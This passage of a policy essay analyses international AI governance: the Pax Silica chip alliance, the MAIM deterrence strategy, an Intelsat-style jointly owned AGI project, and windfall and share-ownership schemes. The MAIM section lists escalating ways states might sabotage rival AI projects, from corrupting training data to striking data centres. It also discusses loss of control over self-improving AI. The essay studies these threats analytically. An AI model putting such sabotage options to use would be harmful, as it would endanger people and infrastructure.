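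Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded the day after the signing that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and dividing countries by ideology. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate anyone.

China has grounds for suspicion. According to New India Abroad, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, told Congress that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". If Pax Silica succeeded on those terms, it would prevent Chinese dominance by making American dominance more likely. The other members have some influence because the United States needs their factories, minerals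 and money. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain the strongest members, but in a non-binding group the others can do little except stop cooperating.

The United States has also been inconsistent about whom to exclude. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the middle tier, objected to being kept behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the system, and all three countries later signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended keeping a version of the tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and more action against smuggling to China. It warned that stricter controls would cut American companies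 off from major markets.

VOA reported after the November 2026 summit that the United States still restricted China's access to high-end chips but allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, which the draft treaty uses as its unit for counting chips, but it has more memory. The licences mean Nvidia's shareholders could earn something from the Chinese market, but they also give a rival access to high-end chips, the main thing a chip club would withhold.

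O'Keefe accepts that if China built an independent chip industry, his club would be much weaker unless it admitted China.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that rivals will not trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger them all if it lost control. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start.

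They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering unacceptable damage in return. They say MAIM describes the position the great powers are already in, and deny that they are advocating attacks. They do not want the stand-off to last for decades. They expect the danger of sabotage to push states towards inspections, which would let a project prove it was harmless.

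A state could choose from increasingly aggressive actions. The examples below come from their paper.

| Action | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | Gathers information but stops nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or making chips fail more often | The developer may blame an ordinary fault |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or deleting code | The developer can repair the damage |
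| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | The target may treat it as an act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Nuclear powers could end up in direct conflict |

MAIM is meant for states that respond to threats. To deal with terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose licensing sales of high-end chips and having the chips report their location, so that governments could track them and disable smuggled ones.

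### How closely this resembles nuclear deterrence

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that MAD prevails when each side knows that both could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. MAD discourages states from using weapons they already have, but MAIM would have to discourage them from building something. A closer precedent is the threat to attack a nuclear programme before it produces a bomb. The United States rejected that option against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. It considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States did attack Iran, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This record suggests that great powers are reluctant to carry out such threats against each other.

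A rival would first have to detect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They are probably right about today's companies, but a government that feared sabotage would guard its project more carefully. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is computing. If AI made research ten times faster, the leader would make 20 months' worth of progress in the two months a rival might take to confirm its suspicions.

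The red line is less clear than in nuclear deterrence, where everyone would recognise the use of a bomb. The most obvious candidate is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. But developers already use AI for much of their engineering and could hand over the rest gradually, so there may be no clear moment when AI stops assisting them and starts working on its own.

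A vague line also weakens the reward for restraint. In the invented example from the first section, a country got 6 points if both sides restrained themselves and 8 if it raced alone. Suppose that a successful attack leaves it with 1 point, whether or not it was racing. If rivals never attack a country that restrains itself, a 29% chance of a successful attack is enough to deter it from racing. If they also mistakenly hit restrained countries 20% of the time, the chance of a successful attack on a racing country must be 43%. If they cannot tell racing from restraint and hit both kinds of country equally often, the threat does not work, because restraint gives no protection.

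*Against racing to AGI* objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". A president who thought superintelligence was science fiction would not expect an attack and might see it as unprovoked aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. But a government that described its methods too precisely would help its rival block them.

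Covert sabotage has the opposite problem. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would help a saboteur avoid blame. But if a developer mistakes sabotage for a software bug, the attack gives it no new reason to fear its rival. A developer that already fears sabotage may also blame its rival for a real bug.

There is a better case that the attacks themselves would work, at least for now. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers or insiders might still sabotage it.

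Sabotage of an AI project would have to happen before training finished, because models are easy to copy. Better methods will also gradually reduce the number of chips a project needs, which is one reason *Against racing to AGI* expects deterrence through the threat of sabotage to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and delayed its nuclear programme but did not end it.

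Escalation might be hard to stop because a state might have to attack again each time its rival rebuilt. Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting data centres far from cities and developing better cyberattacks so that governments would not need missiles. These measures would save lives, though they might also make an attack more tempting. Hatz describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each promised to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such promises, if credible, would remove much of MAIM's deterrent effect by discouraging sabotage.

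*Against racing to AGI* stops short of concluding that states should give up deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war and would leave less time for safety research. This is a reasonable argument for MAIM as a last resort, but a much weaker one for relying on it while inspections are still possible.

Investors would have little protection under such a system. Property insurance normally excludes acts of war, so the owners of a destroyed data centre would bear the loss unless taxpayers compensated them. Even without an attack, lenders might charge more to finance one that a foreign government had threatened to disable.

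### What Alexandr Wang says now

Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and leads its superintelligence laboratory. In his essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*, published on November 22, 2026, he argued that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and now mainly needs specialist know-how, experiments and technical "plumbing". According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he expects AI to automate AI research, which he considers much easier than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

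He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system that improved itself without limits. He also said it was lazy thinking in the industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that a better future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", though he did not say whether Meta was on it.

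Press accounts of the essay mention neither deterrence nor sabotage, so they do not show whether Wang still supports the 2025 strategy. The passages they quote urge companies to choose differently. In 2025 he and his co-authors were sceptical of voluntary restraint, arguing that armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that are meant to trigger a halt.

In a follow-up post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang pointed to a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that all laboratories use the vast majority of their compute to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. Fixing that share would give rivals a clearer red line than MAIM has now. But compliance would be difficult to check, because AI agents doing research can use the same chips in much the same way as models answering customers.

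### Who would gain from a system of sabotage

Sabotage could prevent one power from dominating if several were about equally able to disable each other's AI projects. A power that was much better at sabotage could decide who built advanced AI while continuing its own work. That power might also be the one with the best AI, since models such as Mythos are already good at finding software flaws. The leader could use such models to protect its own data centres and break into its rivals', so a small lead in AI might be enough to remove the threat of sabotage against it.

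Chip controls could make this imbalance worse. If they kept China well behind, China would have more reason to sabotage American projects but might gradually lose the ability to do so through cyberattacks. It would still have missiles, the most dangerous way to enforce MAIM.

For some years, the United States and China could probably each seriously damage the other's largest AI projects, and that may discourage either from openly seeking dominance. Most other countries could not make a similar threat. They might be safer while the two powers held each other back, but they would have no say in where the limits on AI were set and no claim on the income from the AI that both powers still allowed.

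## Intelsat and proposals for a jointly owned AGI project

Countries that cannot build frontier AI themselves could have a vote on it and an income from it by owning part of a project that builds it. Governments shared ownership of communications satellites this way from 1964, through an organisation called Intelsat. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a treaty, modelled on Intelsat, under which the United States and its allies would build AGI together.

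### How countries shared a satellite system

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Without government involvement, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network for the busy routes between rich countries. The American government wanted one that also reached poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, finds that the United States committed to sharing the system before it consulted other countries and without much pressure from them.

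In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to hold the American stake. Telephone companies could own half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat raised $200 million from investors in June 1964. It kept the income from its stake, but the government instructed Comsat's representatives at Intelsat on foreign policy. Most of the other countries invested through state telephone authorities.

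The founding terms appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the published quotas add up to 100% only with 61%.) The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic.

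Members tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a majority of votes was enough for routine matters, and the United States alone held a majority. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. But if members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, 8.5 extra votes were enough, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them.

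New members could take up to 17% in total, and existing members' quotas shrank accordingly. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

Investors earned their return through the prices Intelsat charged for using the satellites. These covered running costs, repayment of the original investment and "an adequate compensation for use of capital", for which the agreement set no percentage. The repayment and compensation went to the owners in proportion to their quotas. Suppose these came to $30 million in a year. Britain, with a quota of 8.4%, would receive $2.52 million, but if it also made 8.4% of the calls, it would have contributed the same amount through its charges. A member made money only if its share of ownership was larger than its share of use. For a typical telephone authority, the main reward was a cheap and reliable service.

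Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to spread its contracts among members in proportion to their quotas.

### How the Americans lost control and then ended the monopoly

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. The Soviet Union could have joined, since membership was open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union. But most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so the country had little need for an international network and would probably have had few votes. The United States also kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small.

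The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 partly because the arrangement was temporary and everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. The permanent terms, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. Each member's investment was now based on its actual use of the satellites, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes.

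A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Even with 40% of the votes, the United States therefore needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal. Comsat's contract to manage the satellites ended six years later.

Intelsat's near-monopoly depended on rockets as well as treaties. Western countries relied on American launchers, and from 1965 a presidential directive stopped rival communications satellites from using them. Europe did not have its own launcher until 1979.

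The United States then changed its position, with President Reagan deciding in 1984 that competition with Intelsat was in the national interest, as Hecker (2005) explains in *Telecommunications*, evidence to Congress from its audit office. In *INTELSAT*, a defence of the organisation from around that time, Pelton reports that more than 70 countries sent Washington letters or diplomatic notes about the US approving private systems unilaterally. The objections had no legal force because, under the 1973 terms, the members' assembly could only make recommendations about a rival network.

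The first private competitor, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988. Competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax, could not be sued and belonged to the same authorities that decided who could enter each national market. Some of Intelsat's owners complained that decisions among so many governments took too long. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda and gave its owners shares in proportion to their investment. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005.

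Intelsat had by then done most of what its founders wanted. Pelton reports that its charges, adjusted for inflation, fell to about a twentieth of their 1965 level in under 20 years, although better technology would have made satellites cheaper under any owner. The way its monopoly ended weakens Intelsat as a precedent for AGI. The allies had won real limits on American voting power, but these did not stop the United States from licensing competitors once it no longer wanted a single system.

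### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, is a work in progress. He does not plan to continue this line of research and expects many of the details to be wrong. According to a footnote in Forethought's version on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions because doing so is profitable.

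The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because they are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip industry, because making it one might deter China from joining. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members.

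The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries and companies could buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to countries that trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. Any country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. Companies would share in the profits but have no votes.

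Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would take almost four months to reach it. A member could train a larger model if the project approved and could verify that the model would be unable to automate much AI research.

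### What 52% of the votes would decide

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it learns, deploying it, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. In MacAskill's summary, these decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty omits this condition.

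Suppose the other founders divide their 15% as follows: Japan 4, Germany 3, Britain 2.5, South Korea 2, the Netherlands 1.5, Canada 1.1, Australia 0.6 and New Zealand 0.3. Australia and New Zealand would then be founders without a seat on the board. If countries bought all of the 23% and the reserved 10% carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision. The other founders' combined 15 would be just enough, but if the Netherlands refused, the United States would have to find support outside the founding group.

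Shares bought by companies would lose their votes, which would change the balance. It is also unclear whether countries outside the project could vote with the shares reserved for them. If they could not, and companies bought 13 of the 23 points, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States' 52 points would be 67.5% of them.

| Decision | United States has 52% of the votes | United States has 67.5% of the votes |
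|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Decides alone | Decides alone |
| **Major, under the draft treaty** | Needs 14.7 points from others | Decides alone |
| **Major, under the summary** | Needs 14.7 points, including the support of five other founders | Needs five other founders |

The founders' separate vote would let any four of them block a major decision, even the four smallest, with 3.5% of the equity between them. Without that vote, the United States might be able to choose the AI's values and rewrite the treaty by itself. MacAskill writes in his summary that the United States would have 52% of the votes, so he probably did not intend this result. A final treaty could prevent it by fixing the American vote at 52% however many shares companies bought.

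In either case, the other countries together could not pass anything against American opposition. Some important powers also seem to fall under the ordinary rule. Permission to train a large model outside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to license an American company and refuse everyone else.

### Dividing the chips and the weights

MacAskill wants kill switches and divided model weights because votes would matter little if the country that housed the finished AI could take it for itself. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

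He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to divide the weights. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A more complicated curve raises the number of points needed, in this case to six.

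The method protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that controlled the building might be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted. The kill switches are a stronger safeguard, but MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to let foreign leaders shut down data centres on its soil. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The United States would find this easier to accept because its own chips would keep running after a dispute.

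### A laboratory like CERN, or a stricter monopoly

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more familiar model for international research. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its governing council. CERN publishes its results, does no military work and does not restrict physics research elsewhere. These rules would suit a joint laboratory for AI safety research but would be much less suitable for building AGI, because publishing the results could help others build it. The United States would also be unlikely to pay most of the cost for one vote. CERN's members receive knowledge and contracts rather than profits, so it offers no model for repaying private investors.

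Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter monopoly in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium would be highly secure, put safety first and distribute the benefits fairly among the countries that signed. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The three set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the moratorium. MacAskill starts from what the United States might accept, so his plan gives it a large share of the votes.

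### Why the United States would share

One attraction of a joint project is that its members would share the cost. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since the countries receiving the reserved 10% would pay nothing, the United States would provide about $578 billion of that (52 of every 90 dollars) and the other founders $167 billion. American companies already raise far more than $167 billion a year for data centres, so money alone is a weak reason to give allies a vote, unless investors become less willing to fund those companies.

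Allies also have skilled researchers and essential parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines or threaten to sell them to China. European governments had no comparable leverage in the 1960s; they considered threatening to build their own satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. MacAskill thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by sharing. But for the same reason, the allies would gain little control, at least over ordinary decisions. The United States already gets help with chips from several of the proposed founders through Pax Silica, without giving them any share in return.

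American leaders would find the bargain more attractive if they expected an intelligence explosion, because they would then take the danger and their allies' likely reactions more seriously. MacAskill thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, he expects cost-sharing to matter relatively more and an international project to be less likely.

The promise to renegotiate would also be worth less to the allies than it was in 1964. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. The United States gave up votes in Intelsat when its technical lead was shrinking. If AGI widened the American lead instead, the allies would negotiate from a weaker position than they started with, and the most important decisions might already have been made.

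### What excluded countries could do

A country that stayed outside the project but accepted the limit on training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some of the reserved shares. The project would distribute half of those shares equally among countries and half by population. If all of the roughly 195 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, China would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person, and the United States $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person.

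China could buy more as an ordinary member, but it would have no say in the founders' separate vote. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, it could expect to lose most votes. China would probably refuse unless it had fallen so far behind that it had no better option, or feared superintelligence more than American control.

The Soviet Union's absence did little harm to Intelsat, because a second satellite network did not threaten the first. A second AGI project, by contrast, would end the monopoly that MacAskill hopes would give the developers time. China could continue its own work, try to steal the joint project's model weights, or sabotage its data centres. Excluding China from AI-related trade would hurt China, but it would also give Chinese companies a protected market at home.

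### What developers and their shareholders would receive

The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Those hired would earn fees, and their rivals would have to stop training frontier models above the limit. The project would own the models, and letting a private company sell them would be a major decision. MacAskill's plan includes no compensation for shareholders of the companies that lost the contract, though they could buy into the project at the same price as new investors.

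Governments could take a gentler approach, modeled on Comsat, by giving investors shares in the project in exchange for their shares in AI developers. When Congress created Comsat, it took the satellite business away from AT&T but reserved half of the new company for telephone companies, so they could share in the profits. However, the 23% of the project set aside for outside investors might not be enough. Investors recently valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Unless the project was worth more than $14 trillion, giving their owners stakes of equal value would use up the entire 23%, leaving nothing for Google, Meta or any other country.

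Governments had much less to buy out when Intelsat was founded in 1964. AT&T had plans and experimental satellites, while today's AI developers have customers, large debts to suppliers and millions of shareholders. The developers would probably fight a jointly owned project unless governments paid them well or had already threatened them with a worse alternative.

### Whether one project is safer than several

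A single project would face less pressure to cut corners and could keep its weights more secure. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

To get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI closer. If the largest runs normally grew fivefold each year, a tenfold jump would skip about 17 months of growth. MacAskill accepts an earlier AGI to gain more control over how it develops. This makes sense only if the monopoly holds. If a Chinese project were six months behind, the joint project could pause for at most six months before it lost its lead.

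Having several projects also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If five independent projects each had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 18%, so one project with a 10% risk would be safer. If each of the five had only a 2% chance, the overall risk would be slightly below 10%, and the single project would have no advantage. A monopoly would have fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes, and all of its models might share the same fault. It might also respond slowly. Intelsat could make decisions slowly for decades because it had little competition, but a project in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have only days to get six of its nine founding governments to agree.

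## Dividing the profits: capped returns, windfall pledges and open share ownership

MacAskill's joint project would take AGI away from private companies. Governments could instead leave AGI with the companies and change who receives the profits, who votes on decisions, or both.

Investors have a good claim to part of the profits because they pay for research and data centres that may never earn anything. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 20 chance of success and its shares will be worthless if it fails. Investors would need to make 20 times their money on success just to break even on average, and about 81 times to match an investment earning 15% a year for ten years. If a government seized the profits afterwards, it would break the bargain on which investors took the risk, and they would demand better terms before funding the next uncertain technology.

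This argument justifies a large return but not an unlimited one, since an investor who would have settled for 81-fold doesn't need the prospect of 1,000-fold. People who own no shares also bear risks. They may lose their jobs or, in a catastrophe, their lives, whereas shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes it as highly undesirable for a few companies to collect enormous profits after humanity as a whole has borne the risks.

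### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators have captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. According to NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, they start with about 7% of the value, and competition then erodes their profits. Nordhaus put the erosion at around 20% a year.

Suppose an innovation benefits society by $100 million every year. The innovator earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. Assuming a discount rate of 9%, which reproduces his result, the profits are worth $26 million today and the benefits are worth $1.2 billion.

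Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, likewise found that only a tiny fraction of the gains went to innovators. An alchemist who learned to make gold could sell the first bars at the old price, but the price would collapse once others learned to make it too. NBER reports that the value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if entrepreneurs kept 90% of the new value, but technology shares crashed soon afterwards.

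The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion at its offer price. If the company kept only the usual share, its AI would have to benefit the world by about $5.7 trillion a year, or about 5% of world output, starting now. Unless they have overpaid, investors must expect either the benefit to be enormous or the company to keep an unusually large share of it.

AGI could be an exception to Nordhaus's pattern. His figure is an average over many industries, and it depends on rivals catching up. A developer whose AI sped up its own research might stay ahead for much longer. It could also use its best model to design drugs or chips, instead of selling access and leaving most of the value to customers. If it captured half the value at first, it would keep about 16% overall if its profits eroded at the usual rate, or 50% if they never eroded.

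If developers remain in close competition, customers will probably receive most of the gains, leaving little windfall to divide. Workers who lose their jobs might still need help, but taxes on AI companies' profits would not raise much of the money. Profit-sharing schemes matter most if one company escapes competition, but it would also be hardest to hold a company to its promise in that situation.

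### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, to raise money from investors. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later rounds. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

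Caps most discourage investment in ventures that are unlikely to succeed. A 100-fold cap would not have deterred the investor who needed an 81-fold gain. But if the chance of success had been 1 in 50, the investor would have needed about a 202-fold gain, and the cap would have made the investment a bad one.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and it issued ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later share sales have probably reduced these percentages. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

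That May, Sam Altman had told employees that the cap made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Investors also wanted the change. SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round, could have halved the round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The exchange was not simply a loss for the non-profit. The table compares what it would receive from a 26% share with what it would receive if the caps had limited investors and staff to a hypothetical $200 billion in total.

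| Total profit to distribute | Non-profit's income under the cap | Non-profit's income with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| **$100 billion** | $0 | $26 billion |
| **$270 billion** | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| **$1 trillion** | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| **$10 trillion** | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation's right to additional shares would narrow the gap in the last two rows. Even so, the new arrangement probably gives the charity more if OpenAI is ordinarily successful and gives investors much more if it is extraordinarily successful, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for. Altman's explanation is reasonable only if no company comes to dominate. If one did, OpenAI would have given up the cap just before it became most useful.

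### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, who later wrote *Chips for Peace*, and his co-authors proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe almost nothing unless AI had transformed the economy. The clause has brackets like an income tax, but it measures profits as a share of world output. The table applies the brackets to a profit of $2 trillion when world output is $110 trillion.

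| Profit as a share of world output | Range in dollars | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.1%** | Up to $110 billion | 0% | $0 |
| **0.1% to 1%** | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion |
| **1% to 10%** | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% | $180 billion |
| **Above 10%** | Above $11 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would pay $189.9 billion, or 9.5% of its profit. It would keep at least half of each additional dollar, so it would never gain by earning less.

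American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts give them wide freedom to donate to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be legal because judges would judge it by its expected cost when the company signed. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 and put the cost of its pledge at about $650 million in 2019. Their assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, but this makes little difference to the argument. They compare the pledge to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay at the time.

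This reasoning has weakened since 2019. People who value a developer at more than $1 trillion presumably think its chance of a windfall is well above 1%. If the chance were 20%, the pledge would cost 20 times as much as at 1%, and even more if the windfall were only a few years away. The pledge would have cost companies least if they had signed before anyone knew which of them might win.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. In *On the windfall clause*, a 2020 critique, Leike warns that companies would have a very strong incentive to find a loophole once the clause took effect. He suggests that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape. Under the brackets above, it would owe only about $2 trillion and should not spend more than that, but this would still pay for far more lawyers than any charity could afford. A company could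 also avoid reporting a profit by spending its income on more chips, which would increase its power while reducing what it owed. Or it could break the contract and leave a court to decide who had suffered a loss and how much.

Competition might also stop companies from signing a pledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that developers need a reason to join and must believe one another's promises. A pledge makes winning less valuable, which should reduce the temptation to release unsafe systems, but giving up 9.5% of a $2 trillion profit would not reduce that temptation much. A higher rate would do more for safety but would also give investors a stronger reason to prefer a rival that had not signed.

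O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. A tax does not depend on a company's goodwill, and a legislature can raise it after the profits appear. But the clause needs no political majority, and it can send money abroad, while American taxes on American companies mainly benefit Americans.

No frontier developer seems to have publicly signed a Windfall Clause, but Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They held about 1.67 billion shares and share awards after the company's listing, worth roughly $139 billion at the offer price, so the pledge could be worth about $111 billion. It takes nothing from other investors and does not depend on the company making a profit. But it covers only the founders' wealth, and they can presumably choose which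 charities to support.

### Open Global Investment

Someone who distrusts companies' promises to share their profits could buy shares instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a governance model on this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). He says the model is close to the existing system and that he is not very strongly convinced in its favour.

In his model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to the public. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including America's rivals, can all buy them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government regulates the companies and can stop dangerous work, but it promises not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell. If it wanted a single AGI company, it could also hold back competitors, for example by restricting their access to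 chips.

The company could issue several kinds of share. In Bostrom's example, each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share 10 and each Class C share 1,000, but all have the same claim on profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accepted common AI rules could buy the others. Founders might receive some of the Class C shares. The share numbers in the table are invented.

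| Class | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 billion | 95.1% | 28.6% |
| **B** | 50 million | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| **C** | 2 million | 0.2% | 57.1% |

Here Class C shareholders would control the company and receive 0.2% of its profits. Bostrom would prefer both income and votes to be widely spread, but the same structure could spread the income while leaving control with a few people.

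He gives three main reasons for the model. It uses property law, which people already understand and courts already enforce. It gives powerful people everywhere a personal interest in protecting the company, and gives rival states a share in its success, which might make them less eager to race or commit sabotage. It could also begin immediately, without a treaty or large government budgets.

The legal argument is stronger than it may first appear. American courts will follow an act of Congress that contradicts an earlier treaty, but the Constitution entitles even foreigners to compensation for seized property. Political promises can be fragile. Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946.

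### Who would own the shares and what they would want

Under Bostrom's model, poor people could buy few shares or none. Bostrom replies that a nationalised American project would be even more unequal. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, and he puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. But he is comparing his model with a project that gives foreigners nothing, and MacAskill's plan would give some shares to countries outside the project. Governments and charities could also buy shares for poor people under Bostrom's model, though they would not have to.

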